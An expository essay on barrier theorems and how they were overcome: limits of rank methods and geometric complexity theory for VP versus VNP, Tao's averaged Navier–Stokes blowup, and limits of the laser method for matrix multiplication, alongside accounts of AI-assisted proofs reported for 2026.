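Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved in 2018 that no choice of rule can show that a three-dimensional tensor of side *n* needs more than 8*n* product arrays. For *n* = 1,000 the limit is 8,000, although almost every tensor of that size needs more than 333,000.

In outline, the matrix for a product array is a sum of *r* terms, each a column times a row, whose entries depend on the lists *x*, *y* and *z*. For each term, the three lists can be divided between the column and the row in eight ways. In each division, either the column or the row depends on at most one list, which has only *n* numbers, so the division adds at most *n* to the rank of the matrix for any tensor. That rank is therefore at most 8*nr*, and dividing by *r* gives 8*n*.

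They proved similar limits for tensors with more dimensions and for writing polynomials as sums of powers. For tensors with *d* dimensions, rank methods can't prove lower bounds above about *n* to the power *d*/2. Ran Raz had shown that lower bounds close to *n*ᵈ, for suitably growing *d*, would imply that some explicit polynomial has no polynomial-size formulas. These theorems need no substitute model, because they directly calculate the most that a method can prove. They made a rank proof of VP ≠ VNP look unlikely but didn't rule it out, because they don't cover general algebraic circuits.

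### A closed route in geometric complexity theory

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed geometric complexity theory around 2001 as a long-term programme for P versus NP, beginning with the permanent and the determinant. They considered the set of all polynomials obtained from the *m*×*m* determinant by replacing its variables with linear combinations of variables, and the limits of those polynomials. They aimed to show that the *n*×*n* permanent, multiplied by a power of an extra variable to match the degrees, is not in this set unless *m* is very large.

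The set is highly symmetric, since any linear change of variables maps it to itself. Mathematicians can therefore break down the polynomial functions on it, and on the corresponding set built from the permanent, into standard pieces called irreducible representations. If the determinant's set contained the permanent, every type of piece that occurs for the permanent would also occur for the determinant. A type that occurs only for the permanent is called an "occurrence obstruction", and finding one would prove that the permanent needs a determinant larger than *m*×*m*.

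Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved in 2016 that there are no occurrence obstructions once *m* is at least *n*²⁵. This method therefore cannot show that the permanent needs a determinant larger than *n*²⁵, but Valiant's conjecture requires a bound larger than every power of *n*. Their theorem does not rule out multiplicity obstructions, which are types of piece that occur more often for the permanent than for the determinant.

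### The proofs of November 2026

Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, came out about four hours before OpenAI's. Its main theorem is that the *n*×*n* permanent needs algebraic circuits of size at least

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

for some constant *c* > 0, over every field in which 1 + 1 is not 0. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the same bound holds for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, and for circuits that only approximate these polynomials. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes.

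Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, but they grow slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and *n* = 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, Anthropic's bound is *n*^(16*c*) and OpenAI's is *n*^(8*c*), where the constant *c* differs between the two. The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates, so the smallest possible circuits could have almost any size between these bounds and 2ⁿ. The bounds also answer Valiant's question about determinants. Because the determinant has small circuits, a determinant that expresses the permanent must have more than polynomial size. Neither result proves the exponential hardness that Kumar and colleagues assumed, so their conclusion about equations for VNP is still conditional.

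An internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. Three independently written checkers have accepted that code, according to miho's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. OpenAI's paper also comes with a Lean proof.

Fortnow's post describes the main idea of Anthropic's proof as a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, which Strassen developed in the 1980s to compare very large powers of tensors. The theory uses a family of numerical measures, and one tensor can simulate another in the long run exactly when none of the measures rules it out. Anthropic's variant splits the problem into two cases, using a rank argument for one and diagonalization for the other. Aaronson's first impression was that the two companies' proofs are similar, with a difficult "compression"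 step that leads up to a diagonalization. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps.

### How the proofs relate to the earlier barriers

The proofs avoid the limit on geometric complexity theory because they don't depend on occurrence obstructions, which that limit rules out. Fortnow says that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and Aaronson says that neither paper uses Mulmuley's programme.

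The relation to rank methods is less direct, and neither of them discusses it. Anthropic's proof uses a rank argument for only one of its two cases. The 2018 theorem limits what rank alone can prove about tensors and sums of powers, so it does not limit a proof about general circuits that uses diagonalization where the rank argument doesn't apply.

Aaronson thinks that diagonalization should get the proofs past natural proofs, as it does for Boolean circuits. But for Boolean circuits it works by giving up largeness, which holds automatically in the algebraic setting, so the explanation does not carry over directly. Anthropic's bound also shows that small circuits cannot approximate the permanent. Over the complex numbers, the polynomials that small circuits can approximate are exactly those that satisfy a certain set of equations, so at least one of these equations fails for the permanent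 and separates it from small circuits. The remaining question is whether any such equation has small circuits of its own. If none does, the proof falls outside the excluded class because it gives up constructivity. If one does, VP has efficient equations and the conjectured barrier does not exist. Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow settles which is the case.

It is also unclear how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier. Aaronson expects that there is an explanation, but he wrote on 24 November that he could not yet give it.

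### What the result means for P versus NP

VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, or even the closest Boolean statement. Fortnow takes that statement to be that shallow circuits of polynomial size cannot count the solutions to NP problems, because any circuit for a polynomial in VP can be rearranged to have a depth of about (log *n*)². This is still open, even though it is weaker than the claim that NP has no polynomial-size circuits.

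Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answers on 0 and 1. For example, *x*² and *x* are different polynomials but agree on both values. Fortnow notes that the fast random test for polynomials can tell whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, whereas deciding whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output true is NP-complete, even for circuits with two layers.

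Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP now is. In comments from *New Scientist* relayed by *Science and Technology Daily*, Tom Gur of Cambridge said the work goes far beyond earlier techniques, though it is not yet clear how widely the new tools apply, and Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP will still need new methods. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, after OpenAI had released more lower bounds, including one for matrix multiplication that he had expected to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

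In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow repeated that he expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines, and wrote that there are no good approaches to the problem. His main reason is that a proof must rule out every efficient algorithm, including those that don't search for anything. In June, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he gave an example from his co-author William Gasarch. An algorithm might look for a group of *k* mutual friends in a network by computing the eigenvalues of the network's matrix and checking whether two at prime positions in the list differ by more than 1/*k*. This doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to exclude it along with infinitely many others. Researchers have not even shown that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, which should be far easier than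 proving P ≠ NP.

The June post also argued that the only known way to handle general polynomial-time algorithms is to simulate them, and that relativization rules out simulation and diagonalization. But relativization rules out only proofs in which every step relativizes. The November proofs show that diagonalization can do a lot when combined with a theory of tensors, but nobody has found a counterpart to that theory for Boolean circuits.

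A reader replying to the December post questioned Fortnow's confidence about the future. The reader argued that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that few people would have bet against human mathematicians over several centuries. The reader gave the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it also required ruling out infinitely many possibilities, and mathematicians eventually did so with techniques that did not exist when Kepler stated it.

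## Tao's averaged Navier–Stokes equation and the blowups of 2026

Barrier results also exist outside the theory of computation. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, proved one about global regularity, the claim that the motion of a viscous fluid always stays smooth if it starts smooth and no outside force acts on it. He showed that this claim cannot be proved by one recurring strategy, which combines the conservation of energy with general estimates of how large the terms in the equation can be. Twelve years later, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the claim is false.

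### The equation and its energy

Let *u*(*x*, *t*) be the fluid's velocity at position *x* and time *t*. Incompressibility means that as much fluid enters any region as leaves it, and the pressure adjusts to keep this true. Mathematicians eliminate the pressure with an operation P, which removes from a velocity field the part that would compress the fluid. In units where the viscosity is 1, the equation becomes

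∂*u*/∂*t* = Δ*u* + B(*u*, *u*).

The term Δ*u* describes viscosity, which pulls the velocity at each point towards the average of the velocities around it. The term B(*u*, *u*) = −P[(*u*·∇)*u*] describes how the fluid carries its own motion from place to place. Doubling the velocity doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

Write ⟨*v*, *w*⟩ for the integral of the dot product *v*·*w* over all of space, so that the kinetic energy is ½⟨*u*, *u*⟩. The operator B satisfies the cancellation law

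⟨B(*u*, *u*), *u*⟩ = 0,

which means that it moves energy around without creating or destroying any. If we take the product of the whole equation with *u*, only the loss to viscosity remains. Adding up this loss from time 0 to time *T* gives the energy identity:

½∫|*u*(*x*, *T*)|² d*x* + ∫₀ᵀ∫|∇*u*|² d*x* d*t* = ½∫|*u*(*x*, 0)|² d*x*.

The energy at time *T*, plus the energy that viscosity has removed by then, equals the energy at the start. In a 2014 blog post about the paper, Tao described this identity and its consequences as essentially the only known bounds that hold for large starting motions over arbitrarily long times.

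### Why bounded energy is not enough

If *u*(*x*, *t*) solves the equation, then so does λ*u*(λ*x*, λ²*t*) for every λ > 0. With λ = 10, the new flow is a copy of the old one that is ten times smaller, moves ten times faster and goes through the same motions in a hundredth of the time. The square of the speed is 100 times larger and the volume is 1,000 times smaller, so the copy has a tenth of the energy. In total, viscosity also removes a tenth as much energy from the copy as from the original.

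A limit on energy therefore restricts small, fast motion less than large, slow motion. If the original flow has one unit of energy, the copies that are 10, 100 and 1,000 times smaller have 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 units. A total of 1.2 units would be enough for the original and every smaller copy at once, even though their speeds have no upper limit. The energy identity does not stop a flow from turning into smaller and smaller copies of itself.

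Mathematicians call a quantity supercritical if it shrinks in this way when the flow shrinks, and critical if it stays the same. The integral of |*u*|³ is critical, because the cube of the speed grows by a factor of 1,000 while the volume falls by the same factor. In two dimensions, where flows do stay smooth, the energy itself is critical, because the area falls only by a factor of 100.

Energy methods also work in three dimensions if the viscosity is strong enough. Ordinary viscosity damps a wave at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency. If the rate instead grew as the 5/2 power of the frequency or faster, the smaller copies would have at least as much energy as the original. Mathematicians can prove global regularity for equations with this stronger damping. They can also prove it for the true equation if the starting motion is small enough in a critical measure.

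Experts had long taken this scaling argument as a sign that the energy identity and general estimates could not settle the question for large motions. But the argument wasn't a theorem, and Tao noted that people still occasionally attempted proofs of this kind.

### The averaged equation

Tao replaced B with an averaged version, B̃, which satisfies the same cancellation law. He proved that for a suitable B̃ there is a smooth starting motion from which the equation

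∂*u*/∂*t* = Δ*u* + B̃(*u*, *u*)

has no smooth solution that lasts for all time. With a little more work, the argument gives a solution that is smooth until some finite time and then blows up at a single point.

The averaging uses the fact that B is completely determined by the numbers ⟨B(*u*, *v*), *w*⟩ for all triples of velocity fields, where B(*u*, *v*) is the natural extension of B to two different fields. Before computing such a number, we can change each of the three fields in these ways:

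- Rotate the field.
- Stretch or shrink it by a factor that stays between fixed limits.
- Split it into waves and multiply each wave by a number that depends on its frequency. These numbers must stay bounded, and they may change only gradually from one frequency to another of similar size. Mathematicians call this a Fourier multiplier of order 0.

The averaged operator comes from making these changes at random and taking the average result.

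None of these changes alters the usual measures of a field's size by more than a constant factor. An upper bound on B therefore gives an upper bound of the same form on B̃, perhaps with a larger constant. For example, one basic estimate limits the size of B(*u*, *v*) to a constant times

‖∇*u*‖₄‖*v*‖₄ + ‖∇*v*‖₄‖*u*‖₄,

where ‖*f*‖₄ is the fourth root of the integral of |*f*|⁴. The estimate holds for each randomly changed triple, so it holds for the average too. The possible exceptions involve a few extreme measures of size, which mathematicians rarely use for this equation because P behaves badly with them as well.

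The cancellation law doesn't carry over automatically, because the averaging changes the three fields differently. Tao had to choose an average that preserves the law.

The averaged equation is the substitute model here, and it rules out proofs that use only the general form of the equation, the cancellation law and upper bounds that B and B̃ share. Such a proof would also show that averaged flows stay smooth, which is false. These proofs treat B as a black box, much as relativizing proofs treat a program. Citing more conservation laws doesn't necessarily help, because Tao could choose B̃ so that without viscosity the averaged equation also conserves momentum, angular momentum, total vorticity and helicity (a measure of how the fluid's vortex lines twist and link).

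Other mathematicians had already found blowup in related equations. Stephen Montgomery-Smith's "cheap Navier–Stokes equation" has no energy identity, so its blowup didn't rule out proofs that use one. Models by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović, and by Alexey Cheskidov, do have an energy identity, but their blowup results covered only the equivalent of five or more dimensions. As far as Tao knew, the averaged equation was the first of Navier–Stokes type to have both an energy identity and a blowup in three dimensions.

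### What the averaging destroys

A proof can avoid the barrier by using something that is true of B but not of B̃. One example involves the vorticity ω, which measures how fast and about which axis the fluid is spinning at each point. It satisfies

∂ω/∂*t* = Δω − (*u*·∇)ω + (ω·∇)*u*.

At each point, the last two terms depend only on the velocity, the vorticity and their first derivatives at that point. The averaged equation lacks this property in general, because Fourier multipliers make its terms at one point depend on the fluid's motion elsewhere.

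Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimir Šverák used this property to prove that an unforced flow stays smooth as long as the integral of |*u*|³ stays bounded. They supposed that such a flow blew up, and zoomed in on the singularity. In the limit this gives a flow at rest at the final moment. A uniqueness theorem for heat-like equations run backwards in time then implies that the limiting flow was at rest earlier too, which contradicts the blowup. Tao did not know whether their theorem also holds for averaged equations. His blowup doesn't rule this out, because its critical measures become infinite.

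Other mathematicians had used exact algebraic properties of B to construct large smooth solutions from starting motions that vary slowly in one direction. Tao gave both results as examples of work the barrier does not obviously cover.

### A cascade that loses to viscosity

To make the averaged equation blow up, Tao needed energy to move to finer and finer scales before viscosity could remove it. The starting point was the system of Katz and Pavlović, which describes only how much energy there is at each scale. In the version closest to three-dimensional flow, scale *n* contains patterns of size 2⁻ⁿ. A single number *X*ₙ gives their strength, and their energy is ½*X*ₙ². The numbers change according to

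d*X*ₙ/d*t* = −2²ⁿ*X*ₙ + 2^(5(*n*−1)/2) *X*ₙ₋₁² − 2^(5*n*/2) *X*ₙ*X*ₙ₊₁.

The first term is the energy lost to viscosity, the second is the energy arriving from the next coarser scale, and the third is the energy leaving for the next finer one. Scale *n* + 1 gains exactly the energy that scale *n* loses to it, so the system has its own energy identity.

Transfer is faster than viscosity at fine scales only if the strengths are large enough, because the transfer rate depends on them and the viscous rate does not. At *n* = 10, viscosity acts at a rate of 2²⁰, or about a million. If the strengths are close to 1, the transfer rate is 2²⁵, or about 34 million. If they fall below about 1/32, viscosity is faster.

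That happens because the energy spreads over many scales before any one transfer is complete. As soon as some of it reaches scale *n* + 1, it starts moving on to scale *n* + 2, about 5.7 times faster than it arrived. Most of the energy remains at the coarser scales, where viscosity eventually removes it. David Barbato, Francesco Morandin and Marco Romito proved that this system never blows up if all the starting strengths are zero or positive.

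Tao considered a crude remedy: switching off all the interactions except those between one pair of neighbouring scales at a time, on a fixed schedule. Each transfer of energy then finishes before the next begins, and blowup is easy to prove. But the equation changes infinitely often as the blowup approaches, so the singularity is not very surprising. This version is still a weak barrier, because many standard arguments about Navier–Stokes also work when B changes abruptly with time.

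### A circuit that holds energy back

The main construction achieves the same timing without a preset schedule. Tao gave each scale four strengths instead of one and connected them with three kinds of energy-conserving interaction, which he called gates. A pump moves energy from one strength to another, an amplifier uses one strength to make another grow exponentially, and a rotor uses one strength to rotate energy between two others.

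The amplifier makes it possible to combine a long delay with a sudden transfer. In its simplest form,

d*x*/d*t* = −*y*², d*y*/d*t* = *xy*.

Suppose *x* starts at 1 and *y* at one millionth. While *x* stays close to 1, *y* grows by a factor of *e* in each unit of time. After nine units, *y* is still below 0.01 and has less than a ten-thousandth of the energy, but by about 14.5 units *y* has all the energy. If the interaction is ten times stronger and *y* starts at about 10⁻⁶³, the transfer still happens at about 14.5 units but takes a tenth as long. By adjusting these constants, Tao could make the transfer as abrupt as the proof required.

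In the full circuit, the energy that arrives at a scale stays mostly in the first strength. A weak pump moves a little of it to the second, which amplifies the third from a tiny initial value. When the third is large enough, it drives a rotor that quickly moves the energy from the first to the fourth. Another pump then sends the energy to the next scale, where the delay gives this transfer time to finish before the next one begins.

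If the energy stays nearly constant while a pattern shrinks to size ℓ, its speed is proportional to ℓ^(−3/2), so the fluid crosses the pattern in a time proportional to ℓ^(5/2). If neighbouring scales differ by a factor of 2, each transfer is therefore about 5.7 times faster than the one before, and infinitely many transfers take only about 1.2 times as long as the first. Viscosity acts more slowly, in a time proportional to ℓ². At ℓ = 1/100, the crossing time is 1/100,000 and the viscous time is 1/10,000, and the ratio between them grows as the pattern shrinks. Tao could therefore treat viscosity as a small error. The blowup still occurs under stronger damping, as long as the damping rate grows more slowly than the 5/2 power of frequency, which is the point where energy methods begin to work.

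Tao then had to show that an averaged equation can reproduce this circuit. He represented each strength by a wave pattern concentrated near the origin. In the true equation, three waves interact only if their frequency vectors add up to zero. Random rotations loosen this condition, and Fourier multipliers then select combinations of frequencies with the desired sizes. Tao used scales that differ by a factor only slightly above 1 (1 + 10⁻¹⁰ is close enough), which avoids some awkward arrangements of the three frequencies.

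Tao acknowledged that the resulting operator is artificial. It keeps a chosen subset of the interactions in B, with chosen weights, and leaves out any that would disturb the circuit.

### A plan for the true equation

Tao also thought the construction might point to a blowup in the true equation. He compared the solution to a self-replicating machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, moves almost all its energy into the copy, and is then almost completely erased. Programmers have built self-replicating patterns in Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. Tao proposed doing the same with an ideal fluid, which has no viscosity.

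The first step would be to design logic gates made only of moving fluid. Thin sheets of vorticity might play the role that solid parts play in a mechanical computer. If the gates tolerated small disturbances, mathematicians could combine them into a machine that replicates at ever smaller scales. Such a machine would also survive viscosity if it started small enough. Tao expected the main mathematical difficulty to be finding reliable gates and proving that they work, and he expected the rest to resemble very complicated software engineering.

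A designer has less freedom with a real fluid than with an averaged one, because a real fluid without viscosity conserves helicity and carries its vortex lines along with it. Tao thought suitable gates might still exist, partly because helicity can be positive or negative, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

Such a machine would show blowup only for very special starting motions, and almost all others might stay smooth. In the 2014 blog post, Tao was increasingly inclined to believe that the true equation blows up for a very small set of starting motions. By September 2026 this was a common view. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), Tao wrote that experts now widely expected blowup with a smooth force, and that it should be possible without one too.

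### September 2026: blowup with a smooth force

A proof of any one of four statements settles the official prize problem. Statements A and B are that unforced flows always stay smooth, in infinite space and in a periodic box respectively. Statements C and D are that smoothness can fail in those two settings, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. About 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of C that also gives D. A dispute over credit followed because OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour about work by Alpöge and Buckmaster.

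OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force confined to a bounded region and a limited time makes a fluid initially at rest blow up at time 1. The fluid's energy stays bounded throughout.

Any incompressible flow solves the equation for some force, since we can define the force as whatever is left over when we substitute the flow into it. Writing down a flow that blows up is therefore easy, but the force it needs usually blows up too. OpenAI had to find a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscous terms all become infinite but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

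The flow is built around a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and leaves along it, upwards and downwards. Moving inwards makes the fluid spin faster, as it does a skater who pulls in their arms, while viscosity carries some of the spin back out. Let τ be the time remaining before the blowup and *h* a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Up to constant factors, the core of the vortex has

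radius τ^(1/2), height τ^(1/2 − *h*), speed τ^(−1/2 − *h*), energy τ^(1/2 − 3*h*).

With *h* = 0.005 and constants ignored, as τ falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the radius falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the speed rises from about 10 to about 1,070, and the energy falls from about 0.11 to 0.0012. The core also becomes more slender, but so slowly that its height reaches ten times its radius only at τ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. The integral of |*u*|³ over the core is of order τ^(−4*h*), so this critical quantity also becomes infinite, though very slowly. The theorem of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák shows that it must become infinite whenever an unforced flow blows up.

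Outside the core, the fluid circles the axis, more slowly at larger distances, and needs no force. The difficulty is in the ring-shaped region between the core and this outer flow, where joining them smoothly leaves an imbalance of momentum. The force needed to correct it would become infinite.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance with pulses, which are short-lived ripples that extend around the whole ring. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but they still transport momentum. Suppose half the fluid in a pulse moves outwards at speed 1 while circling 1 unit faster than its surroundings, and half moves inwards at speed 1 while circling 1 unit slower. Both average velocities are zero. But the product of the two velocities is 1 in each half (1 × 1 and −1 × −1), so both halves add to a flow of angular momentum away from the axis. Two families of pulses, which carry angular and vertical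 momentum in different proportions, together supply the transport that the ring lacks.

An exponentially small outside force starts each pulse, which grows by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex. The same difference in speed gradually shortens the pulse's wavelength until viscosity damps out the pulse. The pulses become smaller and more frequent as the blowup approaches. Further corrections remove the remaining errors, leaving a smooth force.

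Two later papers treat the main parts of this argument separately. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs a self-similar background flow, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) corrects that flow's remaining error with oscillating pulses.

### The staged method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

In the same week, Alpöge and Buckmaster released proofs of blowup with a smooth force for three simpler fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They built on a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that constructs the solution in stages. Each stage starts with a forced solution and adds a much finer ripple. The ripple is large enough to make the flow more singular but requires only a tiny change in the force. If the ripples become finer quickly enough, the final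 flow blows up while the total force stays smooth.

Tao (2026) explained in a post on Mastodon that the coarse motion amplifies each fine ripple exponentially, so the ripple takes over just in time for the next stage. The ripples hardly affect the coarse motion. This resembles the delay and sudden transfer in the 2014 circuit, which also uses exponential growth from a small start to control the timing. But the circuit has to start each new stage by itself, while the staged method can adjust the outside force each time.

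### November 2026: blowup without a force

OpenAI's theorem settled the prize problem but left open statement A, that an unforced fluid stays smooth for all time. Tao's barrier concerned this statement. Alpöge and Buckmaster disproved it in November by a different method. They used AI heavily, and Lean has checked their proof.

Their method goes back to an idea of Leray, which *Self-similar solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations* (2018) describes. A self-similar solution stays the same under the scaling *u* → λ*u*(λ*x*, λ²*t*) for every λ > 0. If such a solution exists before time 0 and is not at rest, it must become singular at time 0, because its pattern keeps shrinking and speeding up. In 1996 Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Šverák ruled out Leray's solutions if the integral of |*u*|³ is finite. A discretely self-similar solution has to stay the same for only one value of λ above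 1 (and its powers), so its shape can change between copies. With λ = 2, each cycle ends in a copy of the flow that is half the size and twice as fast. Each cycle takes a quarter as long as the one before, so infinitely many cycles take only 4/3 as long as the first.

As Tao describes the proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster first computed an approximate solution of this kind numerically, then used rigorous estimates to prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The second step has the same logic as proving that *x*² = 2 has a solution near 1.414. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396, which is too small by 0.000604. Above 1.414, *x*² grows at least 2.8 times as fast as *x*, so it must reach 2 before *x* has increased by 0.00022. For a fluid, the proof must show that the equations do not magnify the numerical error too much, which is far harder because the error can take infinitely many forms.

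Researchers had expected this approach to succeed eventually. In September, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar used a neural network to find a promising candidate for an unforced blowup of the Euler equations. Tao (2026) described searching for such candidates by simulation or machine learning as the more mainstream approach, and warned that proving this candidate stable might still take enormous effort. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu published a readable proof of unforced Euler blowup in November. Tao wrote that the accompanying Navier–Stokes paper has a broadly clear strategy but still needs work before it is a properly written proof.

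### How the proofs compare with Tao's plan

The November solution, like Tao's imagined machine, repeatedly produces a smaller and faster version of itself, but the two differ in how much energy they pass on. In Tao's plan, almost all the energy moves into each new copy, so halving the size makes each stage about 5.7 times shorter. In a discretely self-similar flow, halving the size halves the energy of the shrinking pattern and makes each cycle four times shorter.

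In Tao's machine, viscosity would matter less at each stage, and he planned to add it at the end, as a small disturbance to an ideal fluid. In the November solution, viscosity is equally important in every cycle, because the scaling that relates one cycle to the next is an exact symmetry of the whole equation, including the viscous term. Viscosity also matters to the end in OpenAI's vortex, where the outward diffusion of momentum remains as important as the inward flow. Both proofs therefore had to include viscosity from the beginning.

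Neither proof needed logic gates. OpenAI's vortex contracts continuously, without a computation controlling when energy moves. OpenAI's paper cites the averaged equation as earlier work, but its proof relies on the fluid's detailed structure instead of a custom-built operator like Tao's. For example, the pulses work because of the exact way a rotating flow stretches and tilts a ripple.

### A barrier around a false statement

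Tao pointed out in 2014 that the most conclusive way to rule out proofs by energy and general estimates would be to find a blowup in the true equation. The November proof of such a blowup rules out every proof of global regularity, including those based on vorticity, which the barrier had left open. Vorticity did lead to true theorems, such as the one by Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák, but could not have led to a proof of global regularity. Avoiding a barrier removes one known reason for failure but does not show that an approach can succeed.

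Between 2014 and 2026, someone who believed in global regularity could reasonably have concluded from the barrier that they should look for a proof that used finer properties of B, but no such proof existed. Tao instead asked whether the mechanism that caused blowup in the averaged equation could also work in a real fluid. Regularity did turn out to fail, as he had begun to expect, although the blowups came from different mechanisms.

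The proof of the barrier theorem weakened one intuitive reason for believing in regularity, although the theorem itself was not evidence against it. The proof gave an explicit way for energy to reach ever finer scales faster than viscosity could remove it, without breaking the energy identity. The oracle that makes P equal to NP offers no similar hint about real computers, because it answers PSPACE-complete questions in a single step and gives no method for answering them.

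## Matrix multiplication and linear programming: limits on methods, then solutions

Barrier results can also apply to the search for fast algorithms. Researchers had proved that the main methods for multiplying matrices could not reach certain speeds. They had also proved that the main methods for linear programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints, are extremely slow on some inputs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI found a faster way to multiply matrices and then proved that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. It also found a kind of linear programming algorithm that researchers had wanted for decades.

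### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take two 2×2 matrices, one with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the other with rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product has the entries *ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*, *ce* + *dg* and *cf* + *dh*, so the direct method uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven:

- *p*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- *p*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- *p*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
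- *p*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- *p*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- *p*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- *p*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The four entries are *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇, *p*₃ + *p*₅, *p*₂ + *p*₄ and *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₆. For example, *p*₃ + *p*₅ is *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh*, which equals *af* + *bh*.

These formulas never reverse the order of two factors, so they also work when the letters stand for matrices. A program can cut two large matrices into four blocks each, apply the formulas to the blocks, and compute each of the seven smaller products the same way. Ten rounds of splitting reduce 1,024×1,024 matrices to single numbers, so the program needs 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications. The direct method needs 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

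The matrix multiplication exponent ω is the infimum of the numbers τ for which some method multiplies *n*×*n* matrices in O(*n*^τ) arithmetic operations. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most log₂ 7 (about 2.807). The product has *n*² entries, so ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Counting only the multiplications gives the same exponent, so ω also measures how fast the rank of the matrix multiplication tensor grows with *n*.

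### The laser method and its limits

By the early 1980s, other techniques had lowered the bound to just below 2.5. Strassen introduced the laser method in 1986, and versions of it gave every new record until September 2026. The method starts with a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute and contains several small matrix products that share some variables. A large power of this tensor contains very many such products. Setting selected variables to zero removes many of them and leaves the others with no variables in common. Dividing the number of multiplications needed for the whole power among the remaining products gives an upper bound on ω.

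Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd introduced the family of tensors that most of this work used, and by 1990 had shown that ω < 2.376. Over the next 36 years, refinements of their method lowered the bound by less than 0.005. Google DeepMind set the latest of these records, 2.37117, in August 2026, as William Gasarch recounts in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

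By then several theorems had explained the slow progress. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the standard laser method cannot give a bound below 2.3725 when applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, which was used for the records of the time. Later refinements changed the method enough to get slightly below this number. But the three had also proved a limit of about 2.3078 for a much broader version of the method, which has more freedom in how it separates the overlapping products.

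In 2018 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams defined the Universal Method, a class that covers all the approaches known at the time. It takes powers of a chosen tensor and may apply any degeneration to them, meaning any linear change to each of the tensor's three sides, including approximate changes whose error can shrink to zero. Alman then proved that the Universal Method cannot get an exponent below 2.16805 from any Coppersmith–Winograd tensor.

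Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam (2021), in *Barriers for Fast Matrix Multiplication from Irreversibility*, gave a more general reason. They compared how many independent multiplications it takes to produce a tensor with how many the tensor can supply in return. Suppose that, per copy in a large power, a tensor costs 1,000 multiplications but can supply only 500. Suppose also that *m* copies can be turned into one product of *N*×*N* matrices. The cost is 1,000ᵐ. Strassen had shown that a large matrix product can itself supply about *N*² independent multiplications, so *N*² is at most about 500ᵐ. The resulting bound on ω is log(1,000ᵐ)/log *N*, which is therefore at least

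2 × log 1,000 / log 500 ≈ 2.22.

In general, the limit is twice the ratio of the two logarithms, so only a tensor whose ratio is 1, or a sequence of tensors whose ratios approach 1, could show that ω = 2.

These theorems, like the limits on rank methods for Valiant's conjecture, are direct calculations. They show how much a method can achieve with a given tensor, but they left open whether a different tensor would do better.

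### Multiplying matrices with polynomials

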